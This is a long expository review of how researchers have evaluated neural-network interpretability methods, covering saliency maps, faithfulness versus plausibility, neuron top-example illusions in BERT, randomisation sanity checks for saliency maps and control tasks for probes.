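# How standards for evaluating interpretability changed, from saliency maps to mechanistic interpretability

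## What interpretability research claims, and what it takes to test a claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers can inspect every number in the network and still not know why it labels a given photograph "dog".

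*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces attempts to interpret neural networks back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons can come to encode recognisable properties of the concepts a network learns. Deciding what would show that an explanation is correct has usually been harder than producing one, and researchers have changed their answer several times since 2013.

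### What the methods claim

When an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", a saliency map marks which pixels a method rates as important for that output. The simplest method computes |∂S/∂xᵢ| for every pixel, where S is the score the network gives to "dog" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The more a tiny change to a pixel would move the score, the brighter that pixel is in the map. If the ears are bright and the grass is dark, the claim is that the ears mattered more than the grass. Saliency maps are the image case of feature attribution, the family of methods that give each part of an input a number for its importance. The claim doesn't cover how the network uses the ears to produce its output.

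Other methods examine the inside of the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went through the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found one that, they believe, detects dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. This is a claim about meaning, that activity in the neuron stands for a dog's head. The same network also has a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things: cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no subtle quality that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that can't be inspected one at a time.

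Partly for this reason, many researchers moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, either as a neuron or as a direction in its activations. To see what a direction is, write the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, h. A direction is a fixed list of the same length, φ, which amounts to a recipe for weighting the neurons, and the product φᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present for a given photograph. (The phrase "feature attribution" keeps an older sense of the word, in which a feature is simply a part of the input.)

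A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding such directions without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …, with nearly all of the α's equal to zero.

For the dog photograph, researchers hope the few non-zero terms will include something like "snout" and "fur". The usual motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that SAEs can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Anyone can measure whether the sum reproduces the activations. The claim that the dictionary lists the units the network itself uses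 is separate and far harder to establish.

Suppose a language model, a network that continues text, completes "The cat meows for" with "dinner". Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use this sentence to explain the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activations. Given the activations for each word in turn, the probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If it labels new sentences reliably, the activations contain the grammatical information, but the model may not use that information when it predicts "dinner". A flexible enough probe can also learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

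The most ambitious claims are about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe one in which InceptionV1 assembles a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. For language models, the standard example involves attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains it with the string "ABABA", which a model should continue with "B". Some heads detect an earlier "A", others attend to whatever followed it, and together they supply the "B". Some researchers would not accept this as a full explanation, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how the heads' output becomes a prediction. A circuit may consist of the components that reproduce a behaviour over a whole set of inputs,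 or only of the path behind a single output.

Larger claims need more evidence, and researchers can easily support a small claim but announce a large one. Barez and colleagues describe the most common case, noting that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism that produces it. A researcher who can stop the classifier from outputting "dog" by switching off one neuron has learned something about the network, but may still have little idea how it recognises dogs.

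### Why the claims are hard to test

Testing a classifier is simple. People label a few thousand photographs, and the researcher counts how often the output agrees with the label. Nobody has the corresponding labels for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Asking annotators to mark the important parts of an input does not help either. They will mark the dog's ears and snout, because that is how people recognise dogs, while the network may have relied on the leash. The problem is even clearer when the classifier labels a wolf "dog", because a human account of what makes a dog a dog cannot be used to check an explanation of that mistake.

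Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. A system that learns to write justifications by imitating human ones will probably produce plausible explanations, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. In their worst case, a judge consults a program that predicts reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's real reasoning. They also use an invented system that highlights words in a text to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon notice that nice-looking highlights go with correct answers, and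 they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

What remains is indirect testing. A researcher assumes something about how a faithful explanation must behave, derives a consequence and checks it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use up to 2020 rested on a handful of assumptions, which few papers had spelled out:

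- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method that explains them differently is then unfaithful.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar outputs. An explanation that jumps between two nearly identical photographs is then suspect.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

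None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical behaviour can run radically different computations, which contradicts the first assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the independence of input parts. Defenders of a method that fails a test that relies on them can therefore always blame the test, as they did in several later disputes.

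Faithfulness is also easier to disprove than to prove. One counterexample is enough to show that a method is not always faithful, while showing that it is would require checking an enormous number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg considered the resulting stream of refutations unproductive, because any explanation simplifies, so it loses information and must be wrong somewhere. They asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, such as whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or neighbourhood of inputs. That seems right, but they did not say how to measure these degrees, and "faithful enough" means little without a measure.

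### Three research communities

The researchers who make these claims have worked in separate groups with different habits. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the broadest group. Its best-known products are attribution methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction to show which features influenced it, and counterfactual explanations, which show, for example, what would have had to be different for a rejected loan applicant to be approved. A second group grew up within natural language processing (NLP). From about 2016, its members studied what networks learn about grammar, mostly through probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and by 2020 the main NLP conference had a track for the subject.

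The third and youngest group is mechanistic interpretability. Its founding texts are a series of articles on circuits, starting with *Zoom In*, that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. They described their aim as reverse engineering, by which they meant recovering something like a program's source code from the model's weights.

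The name "mechanistic interpretability" came from Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, who explained it in two 2024 social-media posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce. Around 2018 he worked at Google Brain, where many colleagues deeply distrusted saliency maps. They had some reason to, since other researchers showed that year that the maps from certain saliency methods barely change when random numbers replace a network's weights. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a label that would persuade such people that his work was different and deserved another look. Olah was recalling these events about six years later, but his account fits the record of the time. By his account, the name began as a response to doubts about the evidence behind interpretability research.

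Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label later came to mark a social group more than a method. They grant that circuit analysis was new in image recognition. But when the mechanistic researchers moved to language models around 2021, NLP researchers had already been pursuing similar goals with similar tools for five years. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums and met on Discord, on Slack and at invitation-only workshops, so the two groups often did not read each other's work. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but he did not class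 the 2022 paper he credited for the technique that way. Two papers from 2020 had already used it, one of them at BlackboxNLP. Even gradient-based attribution, which Olah had wanted to keep his distance from, returned as a mechanistic tool.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers. Both had published in the older community's venues, and some of their evidence consists of irritated posts by colleagues. But their point about activation patching rests on dates, and it is hard to see a purely technical distinction that would separate the technique from its source.

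Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, take the opposing view that mechanistic researchers have a different goal. They describe XAI as a divide-and-conquer approach that supplies one explanation for one purpose in one context. Mechanistic work tries to find out how the trained system functions as a whole, much as a biologist studies an organism. They illustrate the difference with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. If somebody sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label without explaining why it overrides the apple's appearance. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake predictable. Kästner and Crook argue that mechanistic work is distinguished by the coordinated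 use of methods to build and test a single account, rather than by the individual methods.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they compare mechanistic work with different kinds of research. Kästner and Crook compare it with LIME and counterfactuals, and their main case is the *Distill* work on images, which Saphra and Wiegreffe agree was new. Kästner and Crook do not show that mechanistic work differed as much from what NLP researchers were already doing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that mechanistic researchers answered the complaint about this similarity by arguing that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models. Such accounts can give that insight only if they are true, so they need to be tested.

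### Kinds of evidence, by date

Researchers came to ask for the following kinds of evidence at roughly the dates given. Newer kinds joined the older ones without replacing them.

| Period | Kind of evidence | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | Pictures and chosen examples | Looks at a saliency map, or at the inputs that most excite a neuron, and judges whether they make sense |
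| From 2015 | Perturbation tests | Deletes or alters the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as important and measures the change in output |
| From 2018 | Randomised controls | Applies the method to a null model, such as a network with random weights, where a sound method should find nothing |
| From 2020 | Converging case-study evidence | Tests one claim about one neuron or circuit in several independent ways |
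| From 2020 | Causal interventions | Removes an internal component (ablation) or copies in an activation from another run (activation patching) and measures the effect |
| From 2023 | Automatic scoring of explanations | Has a language model predict a neuron's activations from a written explanation and compares them with the real ones |
| From about 2023 | Planted ground truth | Builds a network with a known mechanism and checks whether a method recovers it |
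| From about 2025 | Comparison with simple baselines | Sets an interpretability method against a cheaper technique on the same practical task |
| 2024 to 2026 | Reforms such as preregistration | Fixes hypotheses, analysis and decision rules in a dated record before seeing the results |

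## Visual inspection and chosen examples

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient map described earlier to deep image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a model simple enough to read directly. If the score for a class c were a weighted sum of the pixels in an image I,

S_c(I) = wᵀI + b,

then the size of each weight would tell you how much its pixel matters. The score of a deep network isn't a weighted sum. Close to one particular photograph I₀, however, it behaves roughly like one, with weights equal to the gradient:

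w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

A colour pixel has three of these weights, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest absolute value:

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where i and j give the pixel's position and k the colour.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. They showed maps for randomly selected test images, which was better practice than choosing the best-looking ones, and left readers to compare the bright areas with the photographs.

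Simonyan and colleagues also tested their saliency maps numerically, in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest. Entrants had to draw a box around the object in each photograph. The group treated the most salient 5% of pixels as object and the least salient 30% as background, used a colour-based segmentation program to classify the rest, and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%. The winner, a system trained on human-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%, but the group's own fully supervised entry from the year before had an error of 50.0%.

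So the maps do contain information about where the object is, but this result doesn't show that they are faithful to the network. A faithful map of a network that relied on the leash would score badly in this contest, while a method that outlines the most prominent thing in any photograph would score well regardless of how the network works. The segmentation program also contributed to the result. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

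### Cleaner pictures

The best-known successors changed the calculation, largely to get rid of visual noise. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which alters how the gradient travels backwards through a rectifier, the step that replaces negative activations with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the number entering the rectifier was negative. The earlier DeconvNet method, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), instead blocked it wherever the backward signal itself was negative. Guided backpropagation applies both rules:

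R_in = R_out · 1[x > 0] · 1[R_out > 0],

where x is the number that entered the rectifier, R_out is the signal arriving from the layer above, R_in is the signal passed down, and each bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains the effect: discarding negative signals removes whatever would lower the activation of interest, so fewer pixels get a high score and the picture is sharper.

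*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer, whose activations still form a rough grid over the image. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it and adds the grids up, which gives a coarse patch over the region relevant to "dog" and a different patch for "cat". Multiplying this patch by a guided backpropagation map gives a picture that is both fine-grained and specific to the class. *SmoothGrad* (2017) leaves the gradient alone but averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

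M̂(I) = (1/n) Σ M(I + εₖ), with fresh random noise εₖ for each copy.

The evidence for saliency methods was mostly how their results looked. *Striving for Simplicity* points to "cleaner visualizations" than DeconvNet's, shown on the ten image patches that most strongly activated each filter. *SmoothGrad* claims better "visual coherence" and refers readers to a web page with maps of more than 200 images. A large gallery makes cherry-picking harder, but readers still judge the maps by how they look. The paper also reports that adding noise during training sharpens the maps, and that adding it both during training and when computing the map gives the most coherent result of the four combinations. But training with noise produces a different network, so two of the four maps explain one network and two explain another. A more coherent map could therefore come from a better method or from the change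 in the network.

Grad-CAM had stronger support because its developers ran studies with people. A shorter *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) reports that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by the maps alone, even when both made the same predictions. The maps must therefore contain information specific to each network, but this doesn't establish that any single map marks the pixels the network relied on.

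Sharpness was a particularly bad guide for guided backpropagation, one of the methods whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected more general objections to judging by eye. If the map for a dog photograph highlights the grass, the viewer can't tell from the map whether the network relied on the grass or the method misreported what it relied on. A sensible-looking map is ambiguous too, because a good classifier makes such maps more likely, and the viewer may end up grading the classifier rather than the explanation method.

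### Early criticism

Some researchers objected while these methods were still new. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. He suggested that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His survey of the literature pointed to the second. People wanted interpretable models so they could trust them, look for causes, judge whether the models would work in new conditions, get more information out of them, or check them for fairness. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

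One of Lipton's examples, which he took from earlier work on hospital data, also shows how a true explanation can look wrong. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Asthmatics had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation of this model would list asthma as protective, and a doctor judging it by whether it looked plausible would reject it.

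Lipton thought saliency maps in particular could mislead because they describe the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He asked researchers who offer explanations after the fact to specify an objective and produce evidence that the explanation meets it. He worried most about methods tuned to satisfy subjective demands, which he compared to college admissions, where "leadership" or "originality" can serve as the stated reason for a decision that discriminates by race or gender.

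Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two habits in how researchers evaluated interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in some application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as one that uses few inputs, and then optimised within that type. They wrote that both habits relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They granted that an explanation that makes sense to people has passed a first test, since explanations are for people. But intuition isn't enough to tell whether two models that both count as interpretable are equally so, or whether a doctor at a bedside needs the same explanation as a scientist with more time.

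They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- **Real tasks.** Put the explanation in front of the people who would use it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measure whether they do better. Explanations written by humans serve as a baseline.
- **Simplified tasks.** Ask lay people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or to say what would have to change for the output to change.
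- **No people.** Use a numerical stand-in such as sparsity, preferably after human studies have shown that it tracks what people understand.

Predicting the model's output comes closest to testing faithfulness, because the right answer is whatever the model does, including its mistakes. Tests on real tasks measure usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighter, which helps users even though it picks words at random, would pass such a test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) later noted that Lipton, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, had concentrated on definitions and aims. By then, researchers had found technical faults in several popular methods, and the paper asked which research habits had let those faults go undetected.

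### A neuron's top examples

Researchers who studied individual neurons used similar evidence. The usual procedure is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate one neuron, and look at the top of the list. If the top ten images all contain dogs, a researcher may be tempted to call the neuron a dog detector. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* had already displayed the inputs that activate individual parts of an image classifier. Feature visualisation, a related technique, generates an artificial input instead of selecting one from a dataset.

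Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model from Google that represents a sentence as 768 numbers in its final layer. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron. This is what they saw for neuron 221:

| Sentences searched | Number | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
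| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
| Sentences from online novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

Anyone who had searched only Quora would have found seemingly good evidence for a song neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how general the problem was, adding a fourth dataset of random Wikipedia sentences. Two annotators at a time looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

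Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of sentences for neurons, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences. But random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything, produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Across the four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

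Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three sources. First, each dataset covers only a narrow part of language, and a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to come from a cluster of similar sentences. On their measure of this clustering, directions that annotators found meaningful averaged 0.026 and meaningless ones 0.010. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

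They also suspected that a few odd sentences caused the illusion. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric made the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted even without such sentences.

BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable meaning, but finding them takes a different method. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, but it means that most of the apparent meaning depended on the dataset as well as the neuron.

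The study is small, covers one model and looks closely only at the final layer, but it shows how top-ten lists can help researchers form hypotheses. The list for neuron 221 suggested that the neuron responds to questions about songs, which researchers would have been unlikely to guess otherwise. The list can't test this hypothesis, because it shows only ten of 164,246 sentences. It leaves out any song questions that don't activate the neuron, as well as sentences on other subjects that activate it almost as much. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching a second dataset, which is a modest test, and the song hypothesis failed it.

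### How common the practice is

Nauta and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate new explanation methods. They searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 312 that introduced a method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a study with users in 22%, and a paper could include both. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, so they may have missed some evaluations.

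Reliance on examples alone declined over the period. An earlier review cited by Nauta and colleagues had found that only 21% of 190 studies published up to 2017 went beyond toy examples, though the two reviews drew on different venues. But 73 of the papers that reported measurements measured only one property of their explanations, often coherence, the agreement between an explanation and what people already believe. Comparing a saliency map with a human-drawn box, for example, measures the map's plausibility.

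Applied fields have been slower to change their practice. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, mapped 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 in genomics, where researchers use neural networks to make predictions such as which stretches of DNA a protein will bind to. They report that 86% of the studies used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate it, and only 2.81% ran laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successes and typically didn't disclose whether the method had failed on other cases, though Zhou and colleagues give no percentage for this last finding in their text.

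A language model extracted these figures from the papers. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time, so the extraction is probably sound. The search is less reliable, because it would also catch papers that only mention interpretability in passing. The coding rules did not count an unexpected result as a reported failure if the paper presented it as a novel finding. A researcher who treats matches with known biology as successes and mismatches as discoveries cannot find out that the method is wrong.

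Zhou and colleagues also tested how misleading a few good examples can be. They applied five interpretability methods to three genomic models and compared the results with known binding sites in more than 88,000 DNA sequences. The methods did reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern. For two others, SP1 and TBP, nearly all the explanations missed the site, but it was still easy to find a sequence where an explanation marked the site exactly. The methods may have misreported the models, or the models may have relied on the overall chemical composition of the sequence instead of the binding site. It is impossible to tell which by comparing the explanations with known biology.

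## Tests against randomised networks

A saliency method may highlight a dog's snout regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers can't detect this by looking at the map, but they might by replacing all the network's learned weights with random numbers. This removes everything the network learned about dogs, so a method that depends on that learning should produce a different map. The randomised network serves as the null model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran them on the best-known saliency methods.

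### Random weights and random labels

They ran their main tests on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced the weights in its top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and recomputed every map. They then did the same for each block below it in turn, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and clothing.

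To compare the maps before and after, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- The rank correlation between the two maps, which is high if both put the pixels in the same order of importance.
- The same correlation after removing minus signs, so that a pixel that counts strongly against "dog" ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.
- The structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern.
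- A correlation based on the direction of the edges in each part of the map.

To check the scale, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | Map after random weights replaced the learned ones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Passed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Kept the object's outline but lost the pattern of plus and minus signs | Mixed |
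| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Stayed almost the same | Failed |

The result was mixed because gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but first averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank one to the real one. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stays visible even if the gradients are random. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the correlation without signs and the visual resemblance stayed high. Someone looking at the usual picture, which shows absolute values, could easily mistake a randomised network's map for a legitimate explanation.

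Guided backpropagation did worst. Adebayo and colleagues also tested it on a network that estimates a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights, so a radiologist could not have used it to find out what the trained network had learned about bones.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed considerably. Those from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still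 marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The digit's outline also remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input.

### Edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, which outlines the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. The output also often highlights what seems relevant to the label, because outlining a bird, for example, shows where it is in the image.

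They worked out why on a very small network. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up what is left. Let a be 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂S/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1.

The gradient at a pixel depends on the image only through the nine zeros and ones around it. Those nine values are the same throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes across the edge of a wing, so the map shows a line. This happens even if w is random, so the edges come from the network's architecture rather than anything it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to deep networks. A theoretical paper by Weili Nie and colleagues,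 also from 2018, had reached the compatible conclusion that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

### Objections to the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the verdict on guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that Adebayo and colleagues had tested the methods on images where even a faithful method might fail. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network also responds to the digit, and the correct map could be the same for the trained and random networks. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

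Yona and Greenfeld expressed this as a confounder. The choice of task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researcher uses for the test. To isolate the effect of the network, they average over several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x),

where S is the saliency map, M_t a network trained on task t and M′ a random network. The original test uses only ordinary tasks.

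They then designed tasks on which they knew the correct map. In one, each image joined a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to a picture from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first picture. Guided backpropagation marked both halves of the image for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed and the test gave no reason to prefer either.

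This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned. However, the evidence is largely example maps for readers to compare by eye, and it doesn't help the radiologist with the bone X-rays, whose map is still uninformative. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it, but they worry that the test, done carefully, is too weak to separate the methods people actually use. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) found that maps react more to random weights when the input is text than when it is an image.

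Their argument does not explain why the plain gradient did so much better than guided backpropagation on the same ordinary photographs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attribute much of the difference to noise. They started from two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly in tests that randomise the network's weights. But both clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell.

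Part of the explanation lies in the SSIM formula. For two patches A and B it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method that outputs random static therefore gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they score well for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness.

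Randomising from the top also destroys less than it seems to. The lower layers still work until the randomisation reaches them. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark before and after. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, there is at most about a 3% chance that both groups push the next neuron up and the less active group pushes harder. Some architectures preserve even more. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network had barely changed, so a faithful explanation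 shouldn't have changed much either.

Binder and colleagues have a stake in the result, since several of them had developed both LRP and the kind of occlusion test on which it did well. They concede that occlusion has its own faults, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. But their point about SSIM is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but that nobody should use it to rank methods that pass. In the peer-reviewed version, from 2023, they softened their description of the test from "often overestimated" to "can be overinterpreted".

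Two of them then helped to repair the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) developed two modifications first presented in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces similarity measures such as SSIM with a measure of how much more complex an explanation becomes once all the weights are random. Noisy maps therefore no longer score well just for being noisy, but the method assumes that a random network's map should look more disordered than a trained network's.

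The original test remains in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, which is about right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in explanations, goes further. It finds that the classifier's maps change a lot when its weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on what the network learned, and such an explanation can still be wrong. For example, if every map from the gradient method is turned upside down, the flipped maps change just as much as the originals when the weights are randomised, so the method still passes even though it now marks the wrong pixels.

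### Control tasks for probes

Probes that read parts of speech from a language model's activations need a control too, because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Researchers had often trained a second probe on a network with random weights for comparison. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the trained network and randomised the task's labels.

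They gave each distinct word a random part of speech. "Cat" might become a preposition, and it then stayed a preposition in every sentence. The control used the same 45 tags as the real task, in about the same proportions. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, since grammar doesn't help. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

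A selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real tags. However, the large probe learned a meaningless assignment of tags almost as well as the true one, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and made it far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, usually didn't help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large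 hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real grammar and 93.0% on a random rule, a selectivity of −0.7.

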